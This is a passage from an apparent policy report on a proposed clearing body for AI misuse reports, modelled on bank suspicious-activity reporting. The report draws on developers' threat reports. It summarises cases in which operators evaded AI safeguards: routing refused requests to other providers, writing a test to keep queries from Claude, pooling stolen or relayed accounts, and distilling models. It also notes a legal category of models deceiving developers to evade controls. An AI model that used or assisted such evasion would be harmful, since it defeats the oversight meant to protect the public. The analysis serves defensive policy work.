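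A clearing body for AI could avoid some of this trouble. It would probably receive thousands of reports a year, not millions, and could record from the first day who opened each one, what they did with it and whether it matched another developer's report. FinCEN's partners would have to add such records to case systems they built for other purposes.

### Defensive reporting

A bank may face a large fine for failing to report a launderer, but nobody fines it for reporting an innocent customer, so it makes sense to file in doubtful cases. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate for the banking industry in 2018, Baer asked senators to imagine police officers who are most likely to lose their jobs for failing to write a ticket. Such officers would write a lot of tickets. Compliance staff at several banks told Jensen and colleagues that they call reports filed for this kind of reason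 "defensive reports".

Jensen and colleagues summarise a 2011 model by the economist Előd Takáts. Its main result is that heavy fines for failing to report can make the reports less informative. Banks respond to the fines by filing so many low-value reports that the FIU can no longer pick out the serious ones, a problem Takáts called "crying wolf".

Suppose a report costs a bank $1,000 in staff time. The bank has 100 customers who each have a 30 percent chance of being launderers and 1,900 who each have a 2 percent chance. The FIU can investigate 100 people.

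If the bank expects to lose $10,000 for each launderer it misses, it pays to report anyone whose chance of being a launderer is above 10 percent. The bank reports the 100 riskiest customers, and the FIU investigates them all and finds about 30 launderers. If the expected loss rises to $100,000, the bank will report anyone above 1 percent, so it reports all 2,000 customers. Those reports include about 68 launderers, but if the FIU can't tell the reports apart and picks 100 at random, it will find three or four.

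Real reports have narratives and amounts, so an FIU can usually do better than picking at random. The problem is also smaller when investigators search for a name, as they mostly do in the United States, because even a million irrelevant reports don't stop the right one from coming up. A clearing body that compared phone numbers would have the same advantage, although every weak report would add another possibly innocent person to the database and another chance of a coincidental match.

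The evidence for crying wolf is suggestive. Suspicion reports in the United States have increased for years without a matching increase in convictions, and Jensen and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found signs of crying wolf among Italian bankers. They also cite a comparison in which reports rose and convictions fell in the United States, while the opposite happened in the Netherlands. But a comparison of two countries is weak evidence, and reports can also rise because fraud has risen.

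Banks are under real pressure to comply. GAO found in 2020 that examiners had cited about 23 percent of American banks each year between 2015 and 2018 for breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, though only a small share of the breaches involved weaknesses in a bank's overall programme. The largest penalties are for much worse conduct than one missed report. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to Traders Union's *FinCEN highlights seven BSA-driven cases in law enforcement awards*. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the brokerage arm of UBS $125 million for wilful violations, which Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes as FinCEN's largest penalty against a broker-dealer. Such cases are unlikely to persuade compliance officers that their banks should file fewer reports.

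A law that fined AI developers for every misuser they failed to report, but did not penalize careless reports, would create the same incentive.

### What the system costs

GAO studied 11 American banks, too few to represent the whole industry, and estimated that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act cost them between $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. This was about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. On average, reporting accounted for 28 percent of the cost and checking customers' identities for slightly more. The rest was spent on things like training and software.

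The 19 large banks in the lobby group's survey spent about $2.4 billion and employed over 14,000 people on this work. In 2017 their staff reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so about 24 out of 25 alerts did not lead to a report. Bank Policy Institute (2024) estimated that each report took 21.41 hours of work, based on answers from 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets. If every American report took that long, the 4.8 million filed in fiscal 2025 would have kept about 50,000 people busy full time. That figure is probably too high, because a small money transfer firm is unlikely to spend nearly three working days on one report. The lobby group also has an interest in a high estimate.

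Anthony quotes an industry-wide cost of $59 billion a year, from a 2023 study by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. Even if the figure is right, most of that money would go on compliance work other than reporting, and an AI clearing body would not require all of that work. Developers already pay people to look for misuse. The extra cost would be for writing up cases in a common format, answering questions and perhaps checking customers' identities more thoroughly. The identity checks could easily be the most expensive of these.

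The authorities recover little compared with these costs. Europol found that they confiscate barely 1 percent of criminal proceeds in the EU, as Professional Security reported. The figure depends on a necessarily rough estimate of total proceeds, and weak courts or slow police can keep confiscations low even when the reports are good.

Collecting so many reports in one place also creates a risk of leaks. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, a series of articles based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports covering about $2 trillion in payments. The reports showed that large banks had kept moving customers' money after reporting them, which banks may legally do. To critics, this looked like proof that filing had become a way for banks to protect themselves.

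We can't tell from the leak how often the authorities ignored reports, because the files were not a random sample. KYC360, a website for compliance staff, listed as an open question whether the authorities had followed up at all. It also pointed out that closing a reported customer's account can disrupt an investigation, so there are sometimes good reasons not to. The leak still harmed the people named, because newspapers around the world had the reports, which a bank can file on suspicion alone. A leak from an AI clearing body could expose people in the same way, including some who had only asked a model a strange question.

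### What it has achieved

FinCEN ties suspicious activity reports to 5,957 people whom the FBI arrested in fiscal 2025 and to 2,795 convicted FBI suspects. Some of these ties may be weak, and the police would have caught some of these people anyway. According to the IRS, teams from the IRS and other agencies review the reports in 94 federal court districts, so at least some reports reach a reader who wasn't already looking for the suspect.

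The award nominations are better evidence that reports from different firms are useful together. In the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated in fiscal 2025, investigators reviewed 16,172 reports, or about 437 per case. These reports came from 1,414 firms, or about 38 per case. The prosecutions produced 96 convictions and $1.1 billion in seizures. However, agencies chose which cases to nominate, so these may not be typical, and the averages vary widely between years. In fiscal 2024, the reports for 37 cases came from only 339 firms, or about nine per case.

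These totals do not show what any particular report contributed. The contribution of reports is easier to trace in the Fintel Alliance's investigation of cash deposits at ATMs, which ended in 13 arrests. That case supports joint analysis more than ordinary reporting, because the banks filed their 568 reports only after working out the pattern with AUSTRAC. Transparency International France's *Connecting the Dots* (2026), a review of 20 countries, concludes that FIUs help expose major corruption when they work well.

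FinCEN's most measurable success is its Rapid Response Program, which helps victims of online fraud by asking FIUs abroad to stop stolen money before it disappears. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to the programme in fiscal 2025. Foreign partners froze half of it, and $95.5 million went back to victims. The crimes are already known in these cases, so FinCEN doesn't need to find hidden patterns. It is useful because it has the right contacts and can reach them quickly. An AI clearing body could help in a similar way when one developer finds an operation in progress and needs to warn the others.

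### Attempts to cut low-value reports

The American government now accepts much of the banks' complaint. In October 2025 the Treasury issued guidance that FinCEN (2025) says should let firms concentrate on the activity of greatest value to law enforcement. It covers, among other things, reports about customers who break up cash deposits to stay under the reporting threshold. It also says banks need not document a decision not to file, which FinCEN had previously encouraged them to do, according to Mondaq. The earlier advice created unnecessary work for banks that decided not to file, which gave them another reason to file.

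A larger change is still pending. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed to "fundamentally reform" the rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, and the Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July. Supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures and less on isolated ones, according to an October review by Morrison Foerster that still lists both as proposals. This matters for Takáts's central argument, because banks would have less to fear from one missed report. However, the consultancy K2 Integrity notes that the April proposal would not change the reporting requirements themselves.

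Raising the thresholds would cut volume more directly. FinCEN's analysis for GAO's 2020 study found that doubling them would have removed 21 percent of banks' suspicious activity reports in 2018 and 65 percent of their cash reports. Adjusting the cash threshold for inflation since 1972 would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and removed at least 90 percent of cash reports. But in nearly half of the investigations that the IRS opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect had a cash report under $20,000. Most of those reports would presumably not have been filed under either higher threshold. No one can predict which small reports an investigator will need.

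It is too early to tell whether the reforms are working. The number of suspicious activity reports rose again in fiscal 2025, but that year ended just before the October guidance. FinCEN published its figures for that year in May 2026, so figures for the first full year under the guidance will probably not appear until 2027.

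## AI misuse that runs across several developers

A clearing body can match reports from different developers only if some misusers use more than one company's models. Most of the evidence that some do comes from threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they have found and stopped. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published them since February 2024 and had covered more than 40 networks by October 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, which makes Gemini, publish similar reports.

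Threat reports from October 2025 to September 2026 describe about a dozen cases of multi-provider misuse, in which an operation used, or probably used, models from two or more developers. In two of these cases, two developers each seem to have found the operators on their own service. In the others, one developer inferred from its own records that another company's model was involved, and sometimes it couldn't tell which model.

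Some operators moved to another provider after a ban or a refusal. Others split the work among models with different strengths, or used several models at once for the same work. Cross-matching would catch some of these patterns more easily than others.

### Moving to another provider

In 2024 OpenAI shut down an influence operation (a campaign to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it) that it named A2Z. The next year Anthropic exposed one that had used Claude. Each company could see only the accounts on its own service. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI was able to link both operations to the same actor because of the detail in Anthropic's public report. The dates suggest that the actor switched to Claude after OpenAI's ban, though it may have used both services all along.

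By the time OpenAI made the link, both companies had acted. If OpenAI had passed on what it knew in 2024, Anthropic might have caught the actor sooner. That depends on whether the actor had kept the same email address, phone number or working habits, and OpenAI doesn't say what revealed the connection.

In a case involving Kenya, OpenAI noticed repeat offenders on its service and privately told Anthropic, with no central body involved. Anthropic searched its own records and found an account that was producing political tweets in batches of exactly 50, written to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) credits OpenAI with the lead. The tweets had reached no real audience, so the tip probably prevented little harm.

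Sharing achieved less in a case that began in May 2026, when Claude's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed virus research that could help develop vaccines but could also make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model, and the competitor would not have known about the refusal.

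Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and was using new identities within weeks. The platform then began sending biology questions straight to more permissive models, and its developer wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would refuse reached Claude. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, so whether this should count as misuse is debatable. The case still shows how quickly a list of banned accounts can go out of date.

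A user whose request is refused, like one who is banned, can sometimes carry on without that developer's model. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators found matching hashtags and cartoons online.

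OpenAI could see the plan and the progress report but not the work in between. It isn't known which models the operators used for the campaign. The user claimed that teams in the same province had tried the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. If the campaign relied on those, no developer could have cut the operators off, so a warning to other AI developers would have achieved nothing. Social media companies were in a better position to act and, according to the user, removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

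Cross-matching could catch people who move from one developer to another, as long as they keep a phone number or some other identifier. It would be more useful if the second developer could check the identifier when the customer signs up. Either way, the reports would have to arrive quickly. A 30-day deadline like the one for American banks would have been too long for both the virus platform and the campaign in Japan.

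### Dividing the work among models

A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, it used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people in chats with at least 25,000 real users. The studio also paid people to make video calls, which Claude couldn't do. A small model from another provider suggested replies for these workers, and an image-editing model produced the profile pictures.

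Anthropic saw instructions that looked like an ordinary role-playing app's, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, which is presumably how Anthropic worked out the rest. The other developers would have seen requests to suggest a reply or edit a face, which are even less suspicious. Earlier sharing could hardly have helped, because nobody had a suspicion to share until Anthropic understood the scheme. Anthropic then gave the other companies the details so they could act too.

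Three influence operations divided their work in a similar way, although the evidence for the second model is weaker. OpenAI found the first two in the table, which it calls Stop News and No Bell, and Anthropic found the third. The third column is partly guesswork because the other companies have not described what they saw.

| Operation | What the reporting developer saw | What the other developer probably saw | How the link came to light |
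|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News, run from Russia | Scripts praising Russia's role in Africa, cut into short pieces with a video prompt for each | Requests for short video clips | The video prompts seemed meant for another model |
| No Bell, probably run from Russia | Articles and posts for fake African news outlets | Requests for pictures | The user asked ChatGPT for prompts to give to Gemini, after a lead from Meta had drawn OpenAI's attention to the account |
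| A fake news operation in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, from 29 accounts | Requests for news pictures | Claude wrote image prompts but cannot make images |

In each of these cases, the text revealed the operation. The pictures alone would have looked harmless, so the company that made them would probably never have filed a misuse report, and the clearing body would have had to ask it to search its records.

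Stop News is the best candidate for such a request, because OpenAI had already exposed it in October 2024. A video company that knew the names of the operation's websites could have searched its customers' prompts for them. The benefit would have been modest, since the operation's YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views.

A clearing body could also query other developers when one developer finds the product of AI misuse but not the culprit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The style of their code convinced Google's researchers that an AI model had helped to write it, but the researchers did not think the model was Gemini. They warned the tool's maker, which may have prevented the attack. If they had also been able to ask every other developer to search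 for the code, one of those developers might have found the account used to write it.

### Using several models at once

Some people who misuse AI spread the same work over several companies' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that hackers linked to China, who mainly target governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. The software passes each request to one of the accounts, so each developer sees only its own share of the traffic. Google found the link by identifying the hackers' tools, and doesn't say what they asked the models to do.

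Pooling accounts makes a ban much less effective, because the relay can keep running on the remaining ones. Operators can also replace lost accounts automatically. Another group linked to China tried to use a script that registers for a premium account, gets past bot checks and text-message verification, and then cancels.

Cross-matching may help here, since all three developers may be receiving requests from the same network addresses in the same week. Google suggests that developers spot such relays by analysing their network data. However, the relay software is publicly available, and some people use it only to share the cost of a subscription. Two developers that report the same relay may therefore be reporting different customers, one of whom may be harmless.

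Stolen accounts raise a similar problem. To use a model from their own software, customers need an API key, a code that identifies them so the provider can bill them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing its keys for several providers' models. The criminal used the keys to continue attacking that company and others, then tried the same trick on about thirty AI companies in four days.

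Each provider would have seen strange activity from a legitimate customer. If two of them had reported it, matching their reports would have pointed to the victim rather than the criminal, but it would also have suggested that someone had broken into the customer's systems. A quick warning might have protected some of the thirty companies that the criminal attacked next.

### When the developer is the victim

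Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a normal technique when the owner agrees, but developers treat it as theft when a rival does it at scale without permission. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude in 2026 and gives figures for five of them. An exchange is one request and Claude's response.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
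|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not published |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The exchanges total about 190 million, roughly four-fifths of them from Alibaba. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, which a busy software company could plausibly produce. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to the second.

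The other two companies needed few or no accounts of their own. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its customers' conversations.

Other developers have also faced attempts to copy their models. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google tracked over 100,000 prompts meant to expose and copy Gemini's reasoning. Zhipu's campaign involved at least two American developers at once. According to Anthropic, Zhipu wanted to copy cybersecurity skills and first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Fable's safeguards interfered, so Zhipu collected answers from another American company's top model and used an older Claude model mainly to grade them. Anthropic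 saw the grading, and the other company would have seen the questions.

Distillation mainly harms the developer itself, whereas most other misuse harms outsiders, such as a dating app's customers or a hacked business. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to look for the culprits and tell other developers about them, which may be why developers have already begun to respond jointly. A bank has no such reason to report a launderer, who is a paying customer. Developers' willingness to share information about distillation is therefore weak evidence that they would also share information about fraud or influence operations.

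Distillation also gives developers an interest in who gets accused, because the suspects are their competitors. A clearing body that accepted reports of distillation as well as fraud would be helping some AI companies against others. There may be good security reasons to do this, since Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a copy, but it is a different job from protecting the public.

Cross-matching could help find the networks of false accounts, but each network may serve more than one customer. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A developer that saw only the accounts could easily have blamed one company for another's requests.

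### What a clearing body would not see

The largest gap is open-weight models, which people can download and run unobserved on their own computers. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the development work but did not affect the system already in use.

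Even so, Anthropic found the case, because the consultant had wanted Claude for the difficult engineering. The same was true of a Chinese defence researcher who built military targeting software with Claude and connected it to a privately run model. Operations that combine a private model with a commercial one may leave the commercial developer with evidence of only the part that used its model. A clearing body could store a report of that part, but it would have no second report to compare it with.

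Attackers can also hide their identity by using stolen keys. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month of attacks on European political parties and related organisations, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, used one victim's key for about three weeks. The name and payment card on the account then belong to an innocent company, so matching would have to rely on traces of the attack itself, such as the web addresses involved.

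Resellers stand between the developer and the user. Anthropic found one reseller whose relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had used Claude to draft a research application on poxviruses in about an hour. The customers all shared account details, so a match on those details would have identified the reseller but not the individual. Another reseller sold cheap access to "Claude", passed the requests to a different model and stole the buyers' login details. A buyer who misused that service would have been using another company's model without knowing it, and Anthropic would have had no record of the misuse.

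A developer may also have no prompts to search, because some business services promise not to keep them. The virus platform used one of these services to hide its content. If another company later sent a warning, the developer might recognise the account but could not check what its users had asked.

Finally, some developers would be outside the scheme. The virus platform looked for models with more permissive safeguards, so a clearing body of the most careful companies might push such users towards the others. China's developers would be particularly hard to include, since American companies accuse several of them of theft, but their records could matter a great deal. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who wanted to analyse camera footage of a single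 person and thought the request was going to Moonshot's model. Anthropic could see the request, but only Moonshot could know whose account it came from.

### How common it is

These cases prove that multi-provider misuse exists but not that it is common. Developers choose what to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones it has found, not typical misuse. By a rough count, its September 2026 report has 37 cases besides distillation, and about six of them, some only probable, involve a model that another company hosts. That proportion can't be applied to misusers in general, because an operation that uses several models is more interesting to write about than a request to one chatbot for a phishing email.

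Developers also miss some cases that involve several models, because a developer usually learns about a second model only if the user mentions it, pastes in its output or writes code that calls it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably from China, and does not mention another company's model being used in either. The operators may have used only ChatGPT, or they may have used other models without mentioning them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was increasingly finding people who appeared to use several models, but it gave no numbers, and its investigators may have become better at noticing them.

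A systematic search would be better evidence than a collection of notable cases. Anthropic did one for biology, reviewing 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't say how many also used another company's model, and it could not have reliably found out from its own records. To measure the overlap, at least two developers would have to compare all the accounts they banned for misuse in the same few months and count how many belonged to the same people. None of these threat reports contains such a count.

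## What AI developers report and share today

AI developers already pass information to each other, to governments and to the public, but little of it identifies the people who misuse their models. The organised channels mostly deal with flaws in models and software, dangerous abilities and serious accidents. When developers discuss a particular customer, they tend to do so privately and case by case, as OpenAI did when it tipped off Anthropic about the political tweets in Kenya.

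An FIU, by contrast, has a legal right to reports from every firm in its remit. The reports name customers. The unit and its partner agencies can compare reports, and the results go to someone who can act. Each channel below has some of these features.

Some developers publish threat reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven from OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025, or about one every three months. Competitors can learn from the real misuse these reports describe, as OpenAI did when it linked its A2Z case to an operation on Claude. But developers choose which cases to publish, and often publish them months after the event. They also cannot realistically publish a customer's phone number or payment card details, so a competitor has to recognise the culprit from the description.

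### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with each other. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits this to three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure. One example is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safeguards.
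- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share information about possible attackers, their methods and indicators, which are technical or behavioural traces of an operation, such as a web domain or a malware file.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

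The agreement's definition of threats covers attacks on models, so it is narrower than misuse. A criminal who breaks into a developer's computers to steal a model is clearly a threat, and someone who jailbreaks Claude to get help with a pathogen probably is too. A fraudster who pays for an ordinary account and asks for friendly messages to send to his victims isn't attacking the model. The agreement is also meant for risks to national security and public safety, chiefly weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks, and most fraud is too small to qualify.

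The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists the only nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive. Most concern a company's own models and defences, such as testing models, fixing security gaps and doing safety research. Building profiles of attackers and improving systems that detect "potential misuse" come closer to catching misusers. On a generous reading, a member could therefore use a tip about a dangerous customer to search its own accounts. The list does not include passing information to the police, which is one of an FIU's three basic functions.

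There is some evidence that members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that they have exchanged security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It doesn't say how many exchanges have taken place or give an example of one member catching a customer with another's help. The closest thing to a misuse report is in the 2025 announcement, where the Forum says it helped notify researchers at other companies about OpenAI's threat reports.

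The six members do not include xAI, which makes Grok, or any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

### Sharing information and reporting incidents

In the May brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, and companies do it because they expect to learn from each other. In incident reporting, a company notifies an authority when an event meets a set definition. The law usually requires these reports, and their purpose is oversight.

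The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses and early warnings mostly belong in the voluntary channel. It argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties or lawsuits, or if taking part could itself trigger a duty to report. It also warns that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find, a worry similar to Takáts's "crying wolf". In slides for a government workshop two days later, the Forum adds that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

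Financial reporting doesn't fit this division, because banks have a legal duty to report mere suspicions. Compulsion does lead banks to file defensive reports, as the Forum would predict. But few suspicious activity reports mention the voluntary programme under which American banks question each other, so a clearing body that relied on goodwill might receive very little. The new duty would also fall on the Forum's members, which gives them an interest in keeping early warnings voluntary.

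### Joint work against distillation

The distillation channel is the most likely to involve comparing customers. In April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from a Washington think tank that focuses on national security, describes the same work as a plan and adds that the companies will report publicly on what they find. The Forum was already working on distillation, since Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists a brief on the subject from six weeks earlier.

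Distillation is a form of unauthorised access, so it fits the Forum's definition of a threat. Distillation campaigns also use thousands of fake accounts, and an obvious way to find these is to compare payment details or network addresses across companies. FDD expects the work could involve "significant quantities of user data" and says fear of competition law has made the companies cautious. If they compare accounts, they are already doing a limited kind of cross-matching. The same method would also find fraudsters, but the companies would need a legal basis for using it that way and would have less commercial reason to pay for it.

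### Gold Eagle

In July 2026 the American government opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI and security. It collects reports of software vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, and has little to do with people who misuse AI. AI models now find these flaws faster than engineers can fix them, and several companies may waste effort finding the same one.

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse in June. The order, which appears as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury to set it up within 30 days "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry" and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury runs it with the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cybersecurity. It works roughly as follows:

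1. A company or agency uses an AI model to search a piece of software and reports a flaw.
2. Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and removes duplicate reports.
3. If the report meets CISA's requirements, it opens a case on VINCE, the platform that the agency uses to coordinate the disclosure of flaws, as Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains. CISA scheduled the launch of a successor, VINCE-NT, for September 2026. Under the plan in CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, all reports to the agency would have to go through it after 17 November.
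4. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes, which then go to the organisations that run the software.

Step 2 is a form of cross-matching, but its purpose is almost the opposite of a clearing body's. Gold Eagle looks for duplicates to save time by setting them aside, since a second report of the same web server flaw is mostly a nuisance. A clearing body would look for duplicates because, when two developers report the same phone number, the second report is the valuable one. Flaws are also easier to match than people, because a flaw is in the same piece of code whoever finds it.

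Misuse by a customer does not trigger a report to Gold Eagle. Suppose a developer catches a customer using its model to look for ways into a hospital's records system, and the model has found a flaw. Gold Eagle would want to know about the flaw so that someone can fix it, but it has no process for tracing the customer. If the customer has already broken in, the hospital would report the attack elsewhere. The law firm Wiley Rein advises in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that reports of active incidents should continue to go through the existing channels.

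Gold Eagle shows how quickly a government can open a central intake. It launched six weeks after the order, using powers and money that agencies already had. At launch, the White House (2026) said that the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking flaws. The announcement left a lot undecided, including which AI developers will take part, how long findings will stay secret and whether software companies must promise to fix anything (Mayer Brown, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026). A White House official told reporters that the project depends on a 2015 law protecting companies that share cybersecurity information, which Congress has to keep renewing (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The launch was quick partly because that law already existed, but there is no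 obvious equivalent for a developer that wants to send the government a list of suspicious customers.

### Two proposed exchanges

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the draft principles. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, the exchange would notify anyone affected, and participants would study the causes together. No single company could control the findings. The alliance wants to learn from failures without assigning blame, much as airlines do with near misses.

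The proposal followed incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real targets during testing. NVIDIA presents it as a way to learn from failures of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Reports might cover a customer's misuse if, for example, he had tricked a company's agent into handing over its passwords. Even then, knowing which safeguard failed would matter more to the exchange than knowing who he was, because other companies could use that information to strengthen their own safeguards. The exchange would compare reports to find recurring weaknesses. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, points out that an agent's failure often has "no signature to match", so this comparison may be hard to automate.

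The other, older proposal is in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies already warn each other about cyberattacks through such centres. In February 2026 a senior CISA official said there was no timeline for the AI-ISAC, according to FDD.

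Supporters of the AI-ISAC are mostly concerned with attacks on AI companies. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call for a centre where developers and national security agencies can exchange intelligence, because they worry that a foreign government could secretly tamper with a model. Others want a body with a wider remit. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, for example, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center. Nobody has settled whether the AI-ISAC would accept reports about customers, or whether it would compare the reports it received.

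Better sharing in general has plenty of support. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank ways of improving AI security. The experts ranked sharing information and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. This priority covers threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons together, so the ranking does not show how many of the experts would want a central file of suspected misusers.

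### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under this law, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. Four things count as a critical safety incident:

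- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person is injured or dies as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.
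- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.

Ordinary misuse by a customer could be reportable only under the last of these. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have played a specific role, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A developer would have to report a customer who released a pathogen that a model had helped him make, but not one it stopped at the planning stage. The dating apps, the influence operations and the virus research platform would all have fallen well short of this threshold.

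A report under SB 53 must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to identify a customer. One office receives all developers' reports, so its staff might notice if two reports concerned the same attack, but the law doesn't require them to check. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that combines the reports and leaves out identifying details.

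New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely, but developers have only 72 hours to report, and the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The department has long supervised banks' defences against money laundering, but its AI office will still receive reports of incidents, and the Act creates no duty to match customers.

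The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadlines are in a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act:

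| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days |

Misuse can require a report even if the model worked exactly as designed, as when a customer uses it in an attack that shuts down a power grid. Under the code, the developer must report if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The test for American banks is similar, except that a bank need only suspect a crime, whereas in Europe the harm must already have happened. The code asks for information on near misses, such as attempts the developer blocks, only where they relate to a serious incident.

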